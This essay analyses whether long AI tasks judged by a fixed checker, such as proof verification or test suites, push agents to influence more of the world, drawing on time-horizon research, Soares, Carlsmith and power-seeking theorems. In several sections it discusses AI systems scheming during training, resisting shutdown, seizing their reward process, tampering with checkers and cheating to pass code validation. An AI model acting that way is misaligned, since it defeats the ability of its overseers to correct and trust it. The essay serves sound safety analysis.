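# Long AI tasks with a fixed checker, and whether longer work reaches further into the world

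## What makes a task long and what makes it closed

AI systems now complete tasks that would take a skilled person days, and researchers often describe these tasks by their length. Length doesn't show what a task's success depends on. For example, two jobs could each take a working month, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) counts as about 167 hours. A mathematician might have to prove a theorem whose exact statement is already written down, while a salesperson might have to win fifty customers for a new product.

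The mathematician succeeds if the proof is correct, whether or not anyone likes it or buys it. If a program can check the proof, nobody even has to read it. The salesperson's success consists of fifty other people deciding to buy, so the salesperson can do everything well and still fail because a competitor cuts its prices that month or the buyers run out of budget.

### Four meanings of "long"

"Task length", unless qualified, means the time a skilled person would need to do the task, which is the most common measure. That time depends a good deal on which expert does the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from an internal code repository, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR, the nonprofit where most of that team worked, evaluates AI models and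 mostly times people who are new to a task, so a two-hour task by its measure is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

From task length METR derives the time horizon of an AI system: the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The calculation in Kwa and colleagues uses this formula:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

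Here t is the task length, which for most tasks is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The researchers run the AI system on many tasks and choose the values of h and β that best fit its successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

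A model can succeed every time on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the length by ten.

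Running time, meaning how long the AI system itself takes, is a different quantity. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) describes the 50% time horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace half the time. METR rejects the common reading of a time horizon as the period for which an AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up fewer things. Running time can also be longer than the human labor involved. For example, an engineer might spend ten minutes setting up a simulation that then runs for a week.

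A task can also be long because it has many steps that each depend on the result of an earlier one. METR argues that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one problem each and finish in an hour. Searching ten million words for a few facts doesn't count as a long task for the same reason. METR's example of a proper long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

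Finally, a task can be long in the total work done by many agents in parallel. Suppose a thousand agents spend a day on a hard theorem, each trying a different route. Nearly all of them reach dead ends, and one finds a proof that a specialist can follow in an afternoon. The total work is a thousand agent-days, the running time is one day, and the chain of dependent steps in the successful route may be fairly short. We don't know how long a human expert would have needed. It is fair to call this a long task, but anyone who argues from its length has to specify which length they mean, because more dependent steps give an early mistake more chances to spoil later work, while more running time makes a power failure more likely.

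### Closed tasks and open tasks

A task is closed if a fixed checker determines success by testing the finished product, and nothing else in the world needs to change for the product to pass. A fixed checker is a test that someone sets before the work starts and does not revise in response to the work. A task is open if its success depends on how people, markets, institutions or physical surroundings respond. The workspace is the set of files, tools and computing resources the agent has received for the task.

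Most of METR's early tasks come close to the closed pattern. A typical one has written instructions, some starter resources such as code or data, and a scoring function, which is code that runs in the task environment and produces the score. No other autonomous agents take part, and the environment mostly changes only when the agent acts on it. Some of these tasks let the agent look things up on the internet, but that alone does not make them open. An agent answering a factual question can benefit from reading an encyclopedia article but not from editing it, because the scoring function already contains the right answer.

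Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) uses the word "verifiable", now common in discussions of AI training, for tasks whose success a program can check. Closed tasks are verifiable in this sense, but many verifiable tasks are open. For example, a ten-line script can count the salesperson's signed contracts at the end of the month, but the number still depends on what fifty customers decide.

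For a task to be closed, its checker also has to stay the same. If a client looks at each version of a program and then rewrites the acceptance tests, the programmer's success depends partly on what the client comes to want, and the programmer can pass by persuading the client. Human judges raise the same difficulty even when they mean to be consistent. Newsroom America reports that in one of METR's newer tasks, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Success depended on what a handful of researchers would find useful, which nobody had written down beforehand as a test. That makes the task open, although it involves far less human contact than a sales campaign.

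Whether a task is closed depends more on how someone sets it than on its subject. "Find a molecule that scores above 0.9 in this docking program" is closed, while "Find a drug that doctors will prescribe" is very open, because patients, regulators and insurers all affect the outcome. A pharmaceutical company may well assign the first task as part of the second.

### How a fixed checker reaches a verdict

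A proof verifier is the strictest of the common checkers. Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, programs in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a person writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, adds them, and rewrites the sum as 2(m + n). Each step has to follow from a definition, an earlier theorem or a basic rule of the system. The proof assistant turns the argument into one fully explicit object, which the Rocq manual calls a proof term, and passes it to a small program called the kernel, which checks whether the term proves exactly the original statement.

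Everything around the kernel can be large and unreliable without making the verdict less reliable. If faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's kernel at about 5,000 lines of code, against millions in the surrounding tools and library. The paper also describes the kernel as deterministic and stateless, meaning that the same proof and statement always get the same answer and the kernel keeps no record of earlier attempts. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on how long the proof took to find or how many agents looked for it.

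Two further checks matter when the prover is a stranger or a machine. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing piece of proof and keep working, so Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends printing the list of axioms on which a theorem rests. A finished proof should show at most three standard axioms, and a leftover "sorry" appears as an extra one. For proofs from a source that might try to cheat, which the manual says include unreviewed AI-generated proofs, someone writes the theorem statement in a separate trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel or an independently written checker, and confirms that its theorem matches the one in the trusted file.

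These checks don't establish whether the statement means what its author intended, so a fixed checker can still test for the wrong thing. If someone defines integer multiplication wrongly, for example, the kernel may correctly accept a proof about the wrong operation. The manual therefore treats the validity of a proof and the meaning of its statement as separate questions.

A test suite is a collection of small programs, each of which runs the software on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test of a calendar program might add one day to 31 January and check that the result is 1 February. The suite passes if every result matches. In a regression test suite, the expected results describe behavior that already works, so a failure means that a change has broken something. Programmers can also test other properties, such as speed. One task in Kwa and colleagues, which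 takes people about eight hours, is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster while preserving everything it does.

A test suite covers only the inputs somebody thought to include, while a proof can cover every possible input. Lean's chief architect de Moura reported in *Lean* (2026) that a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input, so both stages had a fixed checker.

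A simulation score comes from a program that imitates some part of the world. To judge the shape of a wing, for example, the program divides the air around it into small cells, applies equations of fluid flow to each cell over many small time steps, and adds up the resulting forces to calculate drag. The checker is fixed if the equations, the starting conditions and any random numbers are set in advance. Since the output is a quantity, someone also has to choose a threshold for success. METR set the threshold for each of its graded tasks to represent human performance. A good score applies only to the simulated wing, and a metal one may behave differently.

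### Causal footprint and downstream effects

The causal footprint of a task is the set of things outside the workspace that success depends on and that the agent could therefore gain by influencing. For the salesperson it includes the customers, the people whose advice they trust, the competitors' prices, and perhaps an official who decides whether the product may go on sale. These belong to the footprint whether or not the salesperson ever does anything about them. An honest seller who would never lean on a reviewer still works in a situation where leaning on the reviewer would pay. (Researchers who draw decisions as causal diagrams have a formal relative of this idea, the instrumental control incentive.)

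The footprint of the mathematician's month looks empty or nearly empty. Leaving aside tampering with the checker, it is hard to name a person or institution whose behavior the prover could change to make the kernel accept the proof. The footprint may not be completely empty, partly because an agent might work faster with more computers than it was given.

A task's downstream effects are what happens in the world once people use or publish the finished product, whether or not the agent's success depended on it. These effects can be far larger or smaller than the task's footprint. A proof that refutes a conjecture hundreds of papers take for granted could overturn a field. Researchers would have to redo their work, and some might change careers. The proof's footprint is still tiny, because the kernel would accept it even if nobody ever read it. The salesperson's task has a wide footprint, because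 winning fifty customers depends on fifty separate decisions, but fifty new customers for a brand of office chair change very little in the world.

Closed tasks can still cause harm. An AI system that writes a working cyberweapon against a fixed test has completed a closed task, and the damage comes afterwards. A small footprint removes one reason for the agent to influence people and institutions while it works, which is that doing so would help it succeed.

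### Why length and footprint come into arguments about risk

Some arguments about the danger of advanced AI rest on the inference that AI agents will have to steer more of the world as their tasks get longer. The inference fits human work, where people who take on a project of several months usually need colleagues, money and permission, and spend much of their time securing them. METR notes that most months-long human tasks require collaboration, whereas the tasks in its own suite at the time were all self-contained. Because longer human jobs tend to involve more of the outside world, it is easy to treat a measurement of task length as a measurement of that involvement.

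A month became a landmark task length partly because of a proposal by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. As Kwa and colleagues relate it, an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would necessarily exceed human performance at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. They add that they cannot rule out that a system could cause catastrophic harm even if it completes month-long tasks only half the time. But founding a startup is open from the first day, while a large application may be closed if its tests are written before the code, and some discoveries are theorems, whose proofs can be checked. If the month-long tasks that AI systems learn to complete are closed ones, it is unclear how well that predicts whether they can found a startup. Long tasks with a fixed checker are useful evidence on this question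 because their length can increase while the way of judging success stays the same.

There are three possible views on whether longer tasks with a fixed checker reach further into the world. The first is that longer tasks require an agent to steer more of the world, because more steps and more time bring more obstacles that it would benefit from controlling. The second is that a fixed checker keeps the causal footprint constant however long the work takes, because the verdict depends only on the product. The third is that no running system is fully closed, because even a search for a proof needs machines, electricity and people who let it continue, and a longer search needs them for longer.

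## The view that longer tasks require steering more of the world

In 2023, some people pointed out that language models did impressive work without seeming to want anything, and asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, answered in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He argued that the AI systems of the time seemed to want little for the same reason that they were bad at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects, and that they would want things once they became good at long tasks.

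### Obstacles nobody planned for

Soares uses "want" in a behaviorist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But we might start to describe a blender as having a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

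A long task takes place in what Soares calls a "large, unobserved, surprising world", so something will go wrong that nobody planned for. To finish reliably, a system has to work out what went wrong, find a way around it and return to its original target instead of moving to a new one each time. From the outside, that looks like wanting. Soares thinks it would be a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise", if AIs succeeded at such tasks without more wanting.

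Writing out a full plan at the start and then following it doesn't help. Soares gives the example of a reasoner doing biological experiments, in an earlier comment that a participant quoted in the discussion of the post. The full plan would need a branch for every possible result, and the branches for surprising results would have to include all the rethinking those results call for. Nobody could write such a plan, so something has to keep reasoning while the work goes on.

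Soares also claims, with less argument, that the system might not end up wanting what its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. An AI could likewise become very good at getting past obstacles while pursuing something its developers never intended, and developers who tried to shut it down would be another obstacle for it to get past.

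### What the chess example concedes

Soares himself raises the awkward case of chess programs, which plan further ahead than many AI systems do and win however the opponent moves. In the behaviorist sense, a chess program wants checkmate because it reliably steers the board there. Soares treats this as a matter of degree. In his view, chess needs some long-range planning and produces some wanting, and harder tasks will need more planning and produce more wanting.

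But the chess program steers only what is on the board. A commenter on Soares's post noted that the program does nothing to stop you if you flip the board over, swap pieces mid-game or refuse to make its moves for it. The commenter concluded that either the program doesn't want to win, so long-range planning is possible without wanting, or it does want to win, and we can't infer anything about behavior in the real world from such wants.

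Another commenter replied that the program's goal is limited to winning within the space in which it operates, because it receives only board positions and outputs only moves. If a model with broad knowledge of the world and the ability to output any text were trained extremely hard never to lose at chess, it might find ways to avoid losing that involve acting on the world outside the game. A third commenter thought such a model would refuse to play, because then it could not lose. Chess therefore shows that long-range planning can have a narrow reach when the system can do nothing else. A general-purpose agent with a terminal and perhaps an internet connection can do other things, so its work on a long proof is a better test than chess of whether longer tasks reach further into the world.

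Another comment in the same discussion is about design work, such as designing a rocket to a written specification, which is close to a closed task. The commenter found Soares convincing on plans that have to survive events in the world, but doubted that his argument covers design. The commenter also guessed that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, would reply that design involves trying an idea, seeing it fail and trying another, so it has the same structure as getting past obstacles in the world. That seems right, and it applies to proofs as well. A mathematician who discovers in the third week that a key lemma is false has to find another route to the same theorem. A long closed task can therefore be full of unexpected obstacles, but in a proof they are in the mathematics rather than in the outside world.

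### Whether long training produces goals that reach further

An AI could pursue a result persistently for a month without caring what happens afterward. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks whether training on long tasks makes an AI more likely to have goals that extend past the end of the task. The report is about scheming, in which an AI fakes good behavior during training to gain power. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training can reward or penalize an action's consequences.

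Suppose a training episode lasts a month. Training can't penalize the model for ignoring distant galaxies trillions of years from now, because nothing then can affect the training. It does penalize the model for giving up some of this month's reward for the sake of those galaxies. Carlsmith notes that this argument applies equally to episodes of five minutes and of a year, so longer episodes put no direct pressure on a model to care about the indefinite future.

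Carlsmith still thinks long episodes make scheming somewhat more likely. A model trained on them will be more used to reasoning about long-term consequences and better at predicting them, and a schemer needs both. Carlsmith also has a vaguer intuition that a model that cares about the next year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one that cares about the next five minutes, but doesn't know how to justify it. A model can also be dangerous without a goal beyond the episode. One that wants only this month's reward has an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if that would increase its reward within the month.

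Episode length refers to running time rather than task length. A company's profit over the next year takes a year to arrive, however fast the AI works. Waiting a year for each round of training would be far too slow, so Carlsmith expects that developers may instead reward short-term behavior they judge likely to produce the profit. Their judgments will be noisy. They may see that a strategy looks profitable but miss that it does a lot of damage elsewhere. Such mistakes make it easier to instill the wrong long-term goal by accident.

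Closed tasks mostly avoid this problem. If an AI takes an afternoon to find a proof that would take a mathematician a month, a proof verifier can check it that evening. The episode is then short, and the score shows exactly whether the proof is valid. Carlsmith's concerns partly apply when the search itself runs for weeks, but they seem much weaker for training on long closed tasks than on long open ones.

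### Options and the discount factor

The mathematical support for this view comes mainly from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), in which Alexander Turner and colleagues studied idealized agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. The philosopher David Thorstad restates their main theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), then criticizes how people use them.

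Each agent has a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its full value. A reward of 100 points that arrives after 100 steps is worth about 0.003 points now if γ is 0.9, and about 37 if γ is 0.99. An agent with a low discount factor has almost no reason to work toward a distant result, so anyone who wants an agent to do long tasks for a reward at the end has to give it a high one.

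Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other leads to the entrance of a room, where the agent can stay or move on to one of two further states and remain there. The agent gets 6 points for each step in shutdown, 2 for each step at the entrance, and 9 or 4 for each step in the further states. Counting from the first step behind the door, the discounted total is 6/(1 − γ) for shutdown. For the room it is 2 + 9γ/(1 − γ), because the agent spends one step at the entrance and then stays in the best state.

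The rewards 6, 2, 9 and 4 were arbitrary. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on particular rewards, so they consider every way of assigning the same rewards to the states. Four rewards and four states give 24 assignments, and the last column of the table shows how many of them make the room the better choice.

| Discount factor γ | Total value of shutdown | Total value of the room | Assignments that favor the room |
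|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 3 | 12 of 24 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 11 | 16 of 24 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 83 | 18 of 24 |

The room does better as γ rises because reaching its extra options takes the agent one step at the entrance, and a patient agent discounts that delay only slightly. The argument from task length might therefore be that long tasks need patient agents, and patient agents more often prefer to keep their options open.

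The theorems depend less on patience than this example suggests. As Thorstad restates them, if the possible futures behind one door include a relabeled copy of those behind the other, at least as many assignments favor the door with more futures as favor the other, and this holds for every discount factor. Turner and colleagues do assume far-sightedness in two other claims. They show that agents that maximize their average reward, without discounting, tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them.

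### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad mainly objects that people use these theorems to argue that AI will permanently disempower humanity, a much stronger conclusion than the theorems support. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that likes shutdown best could count as seeking power by shutting itself down. And an agent that values keeping its options open may still not value them enough to do anything terrible for them. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught.

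The counting method also depends on how the modeler defines the states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward assignments favor going there. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, but this reply abandons the count of states on which the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied. If the defender instead accepts that most agents would enter Dreamland, developers could easily make those agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland to enter.

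Thorstad also objects that developers don't assign rewards at random. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of those four acts would rank another act above helping, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to attack her.

For closed tasks, the choice of states matters most. If the states are the partial proofs an agent might have written, keeping options open means not giving up too early on a promising approach, and a patient agent will do more of this without affecting anyone. The theorems apply to the outside world only if the states already include it, so they can't show that a longer task involves more of it.

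### A proposal to regulate long-term planning agents

The link between long horizons and loss of control already appears in a policy proposal. In the short *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They also want mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

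Cohen and colleagues start from agents that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning) and plan better than humans over long horizons. According to a press release for their article, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), such an agent has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if it aims to maximize its reward and humans at some point withhold that reward. They extend this to long-term planning agents in general, and they think tests are unlikely to uncover the danger in the most capable ones. They therefore propose a ban on building such agents rather than a safety test before release. *Position* (2025) makes a related proposal to regulate AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, on the grounds that limits on computing power are not enough.

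If an agent can work on a long task without having much influence over the world, a rule based only on task length will treat an agent that spends weeks on a proof like one that spends weeks running a company. Supporters of such a rule can fairly reply that the same general-purpose system might do both jobs, so the law has to address what the system can do rather than its current task. But the case for the rule then depends on a claim about how abilities and habits carry over between tasks, which is harder to establish than a claim about long tasks.

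### Reward across varied settings

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under Soares's post that wanting has little to do with the length of a task. He argued that a system that gets high reward across a wide variety of settings is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently accompanies it, and that this tendency grows as systems become more generally competent. Christiano also thought that AI systems were already getting better at longer tasks without becoming more "want-y", and that Soares should have counted this as evidence against the view.

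Christiano also argued that Soares's definition is too broad to support a warning. Language models already suggest ways around obstacles when someone asks them to achieve a goal, so by that definition they already want things. But their user can change what they want by typing a different prompt, while the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants. Another participant answered that a model still wants things even if people can control what it wants, and that whether they will keep that control is a separate question. A third participant described how an AI might do long-term work without wanting anything long-term. A person would review one hour of the AI's actions at a time and rate how well they serve a six-month objective, and the AI may then care only about the next rating.

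If Christiano is right, concern about closed tasks should focus on the variety of the training, not the length of any one task. For an agent trained on thousands of different problems with automatic checkers, passing the checker is the one thing that has always accompanied reward. The agent might come to pursue passing as a goal, which would be a reason to worry about checker tampering on short tasks as well as long ones.

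One commenter on the post gave a bound on how often a system that is good at an intended task X would fail at some unwanted project Y. Suppose the system completes X except when it meets obstacles whose total probability is at most ε, and let δ be the probability of meeting obstacles that could stop Y but aren't obstacles to X. Then the obstacles that could stop the system from completing Y have a probability of at most ε + δ. If ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.03, the system fails at Y at most 5% of the time, so it is almost as good at Y as at X. If X is a proof and Y is a takeover, δ should be large, because people would resist the takeover but not the proof. With the same ε and a δ of 0.6, the bound only shows that the takeover fails at most 62% of the time, which is too weak to serve as a warning. The commenter allowed that the easiest way to get good at X might be to develop a much more general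 ability that also works for Y, and called this plausible but also plausibly false.

### From useful work to a goal-driven agent

*MIRI's “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* is a reply to a later MIRI argument of the same kind. The post uses "diagnostic dilution" to mean replacing what you know with something vaguer and reasoning from that instead. For example, it would be a mistake to expect a new acquaintance to have over a million children because the number of children a person has is always a nonnegative 32-bit integer and almost all of those integers are above a million.

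The post applies this to an AI that builds football stadiums. The AI would have to deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate over planning permission and put the stadium ahead of a statue out front, so it would behave in many goal-directed ways. As the post presents the argument, MIRI then moves to goal-directed systems in general, adds that these often try to eliminate agents that threaten them, and concludes that the stadium builder probably would too. But this follows only if we ignore what the AI is for. We knew it would have to deal with suppliers because we imagined it building a stadium, and imagining the same work shows that it doesn't need to eliminate anybody.

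A commenter defended the argument with an inequality. The switch is badly misleading only if systems that do long tasks are rare among goal-driven systems. For example, if only 5% of goal-driven systems would leave threatening agents alone, but half of those that do long tasks would, then those that do long tasks make up at most 10% of goal-driven systems (0.05 / 0.5). The commenter thought that implausible, because systems that do long tasks are the standard example of goal-driven systems. The post's author replied that they could easily be that rare, because MIRI's general claim covers an imagined population of all possible goal-driven agents, and systems that do any particular useful job are a tiny part of it.

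The same commenter objected that a stadium is eventually finished. If the AI's goal is instead to maximize a stadium's income indefinitely, taking over the global economy starts to look useful. The objection is somewhat persuasive for the stadium example, but less so for closed tasks, most of which end when the product passes the check. Tasks graded by a simulation score with no threshold are an exception, since the agent can always try for a higher score.

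The post describes two ways the conclusion could still hold. The AI might have to build its stadium while under attack, or smart systems that show some signs of goal-directedness might also develop the other traits of goal-driven agents. As evidence against the second, the post's author cites experience with AI coding systems, which clearly try to produce code that passes validation and sometimes cheat to do so. The author had never seen them talk users into easier specifications or discourage strict tests, though both would have helped the code pass. This is one user's impression of models from around the time of Claude 4, and agents have become far more capable since.

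### The step a long closed task would have to break

Soares starts from the claim that longer tasks bring more unforeseen obstacles, and that a reliable agent gets past them and returns to its target. Long closed tasks give no reason to doubt this. The false lemma in the third week is such an obstacle, and the agent that finds another route behaves as Soares describes.

Long tasks with a fixed checker could refute the next step in the argument, that getting past more obstacles means steering more of the world. To do so, a task would need a long chain of dependent steps, since a thousand short attempts in parallel don't test the claim. It would also have to go wrong in ways nobody planned for. The agent would have to be able to affect people and institutions, unlike a chess program, but have nothing to gain from doing so because every obstacle lay inside the workspace. If AI systems complete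 tasks like that, and the tasks keep getting longer, then length alone doesn't force an agent to steer more of the world.

Soares could accept all of this and still expect trouble. An agent that has learned to get past every obstacle in a proof might treat a shutdown order as another obstacle when it works on a different task. Researchers can't tell from the proof whether it would, so they would have to watch what the agent does on open tasks.

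## The view that a fixed checker keeps the footprint constant

On the view that a fixed checker keeps the footprint constant, every obstacle in a long closed task is like the mathematician's false lemma, which creates more work but doesn't require anyone else's agreement. A longer task means more drafts and failed attempts inside the agent's workspace, but the result doesn't come to depend on any new person or institution. A proof that takes a year would then give an agent no more reason to influence the world than a proof that takes an hour.

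To test this claim, we need to work out which things an agent could benefit from influencing. Researchers have a formal method for this that starts from a diagram of the task.

### Finding what an agent could gain by influencing

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a set of nodes with arrows from causes to effects. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, a utility node for the agent's score, and a chance node for anything else that can vary. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses. The arrows can't form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain that such a diagram can show what an agent wants to know and what it wants to control, even if nobody fully understands how the agent works inside.

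*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't influence who falls ill. The lecturer also knows the reviews of a recent paper, but can't change them, and changing them wouldn't improve the test results. The lecturer therefore has a reason to control only attendance and the test results.

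Carey and colleagues call this reason a control incentive. Tom Everitt and others from the same group renamed it the instrumental control incentive in *Agent Incentives* (2021). An agent has this incentive on a variable X if, whichever optimal policy it follows, there is a situation that can arise and an alternative decision d for which

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the agent's score and E is its expected value in that situation. On the left, X alone behaves as if the agent had chosen d, while everything else follows from the agent's actual choice. If the two sides differ, the decision affects the score at least partly through X.

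Suppose an agent that runs a shop can send a reviewer a free sample, which costs the shop 5. The sample raises the chance of a good review from 30% to 80%. The shop earns 100 after a good review and 40 otherwise. Sending the sample is the better choice, with an expected score of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 − 5 = 83. Now suppose the agent sends the sample but the chance of a good review stays at 30%, as if it had sent nothing. The shop still pays for the sample, so the expected score is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 − 5 = 53. Because 53 differs from 83, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the review.

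The same calculation for the delivery van's mileage gives 83 both times. The agent's decision changes the mileage, but the mileage doesn't change the score, so it is a side effect and not part of the task's causal footprint.

The arrows in the diagram are often enough to rule out an instrumental control incentive on X, because the incentive is possible only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Without such a path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. If there is a path, some choice of numbers that fits the diagram produces it, but the actual numbers may not. This graphical criterion is therefore better at ruling incentives out than at showing that they exist, and the argument about closed tasks needs to rule them out.

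An earlier definition by Everitt and colleagues also counted things that would help an agent but that it can't bring about. By that definition, as Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately. The newer definition counts only what the agent's decision can affect, so the answer depends on the agent's abilities as well as on the task. If someone gives a chess program an email account, the diagram may need new arrows even though the rules of chess haven't changed.

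### Ten drafts and ten thousand

Suppose an agent searching for a proof writes n drafts, and its score depends only on whether the kernel accepts the last one. We can treat the agent's whole policy, meaning its rule for what to do in every situation, as a single decision. The policy shapes the first draft, each draft and its error messages shape the next, and the last draft determines the score:

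policy → draft 1 → draft 2 → … → draft n → score

All n drafts lie on the path, so the agent may have an incentive to control each one. But the drafts are all in the workspace, and the path contains no outside variables whether n is 10 or 10,000.

Suppose an agent runs a shop for n weeks and its score is the total profit. Each week it deals with three new outside parties, such as a supplier, a reviewer and a large customer. The agent's actions affect how they respond, and their responses affect the profit. So there are 3n outside variables on a path to the score, which is 30 after ten weeks and 156 after a year. The agent may have nothing to gain from some of them, but we can't rule any of them out from the diagram.

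The shop's footprint grows because it keeps dealing with new parties. If it dealt with the same supplier, reviewer and customer every week, the number of parties would still be three after fifty years. So even an open task can get longer without involving more parties.

The zero for the proof search also depends on the agent having nobody to ask for help. If it can email a specialist, the policy can affect the last draft through the specialist's reply. The agent might then gain by flattering the specialist or exaggerating how urgent the problem is, even though the kernel is as strict as before. With a fixed checker, outside help can raise the score only by improving the finished product, unless the agent tampers with the checker. But that help can still be useful, and an agent that has been stuck for a month has more reason to ask for it than one that has been stuck for an hour.

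This makes the claim weaker but more believable. With a fixed checker, the footprint can stay the same as a task gets longer, and it does if the workspace already holds everything the agent can use. The diagram also leaves out the checker itself and the machines that run the search. People who think no running system is fully closed would add them.

### What the single decision hides

Everitt and colleagues proved their criterion for diagrams with one decision, but an agent that works for a month makes thousands. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proves the first complete criterion for several decisions, but for a related quantity, the value of information, which is how much more an agent can score if it observes a variable before choosing. The theorem doesn't cover the incentive to control a variable.

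A diagram can mislead in additional ways when an agent makes several decisions. Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row and its score depends on both. Remembering the first choice doesn't help it make the second, because it could have settled the first in advance and would already know it. The graphical test nevertheless indicates that remembering might help. For this reason, Van Merwijk and colleagues had to leave the memory of past decisions out of their theorem. They also assume that an agent can always choose its best next rule without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This holds for an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done, but it can fail for one that loses its early records and continues from incomplete notes.

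Treating the whole policy as one decision avoids these difficulties, but the diagram no longer shows when the agent could gain from an action. In the shop, for example, it doesn't show whether the agent could gain by pressuring a supplier in the first week or only in the thirtieth, after sales have fallen. Treating the policy this way also assumes that the agent chooses it at the start and sticks to it. If developers reward each step separately, the agent's steps may not form a policy that is optimal for the whole task.

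These losses matter less for the proof search than they might seem to, because the argument depends only on the agent having no way to reach an outside person who could help. Splitting its policy into 10,000 separate decisions doesn't create a way.

The larger limitation is that incentives are an imperfect way to predict an agent's behavior, as Carey and colleagues say of their own analysis. It assumes that the agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals. The utility node in the proof diagram is the kernel's verdict, but an agent might care about something else as well. If training on other tasks has given it a habit of seeking influence, it could seek influence during a proof search even though this wouldn't help the proof. The diagram can show that the task gives the agent no reason to do this, but it can't rule out that the agent has other reasons.

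### Experiments that change only the length

A few experiments make a task longer while holding the rest fixed. In one of the cleanest, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. If "chair" was 14 and "table" was −30, the total after both was −16.

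The models were given the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the list), so they only had to do the sums. The number of steps was the number of turns times the number of words per turn. With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the two smallest models tested were almost always right on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

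The simplest explanation is that small errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. The length H at which its success rate falls to s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the required success rate s is 50%, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete a task of about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long.

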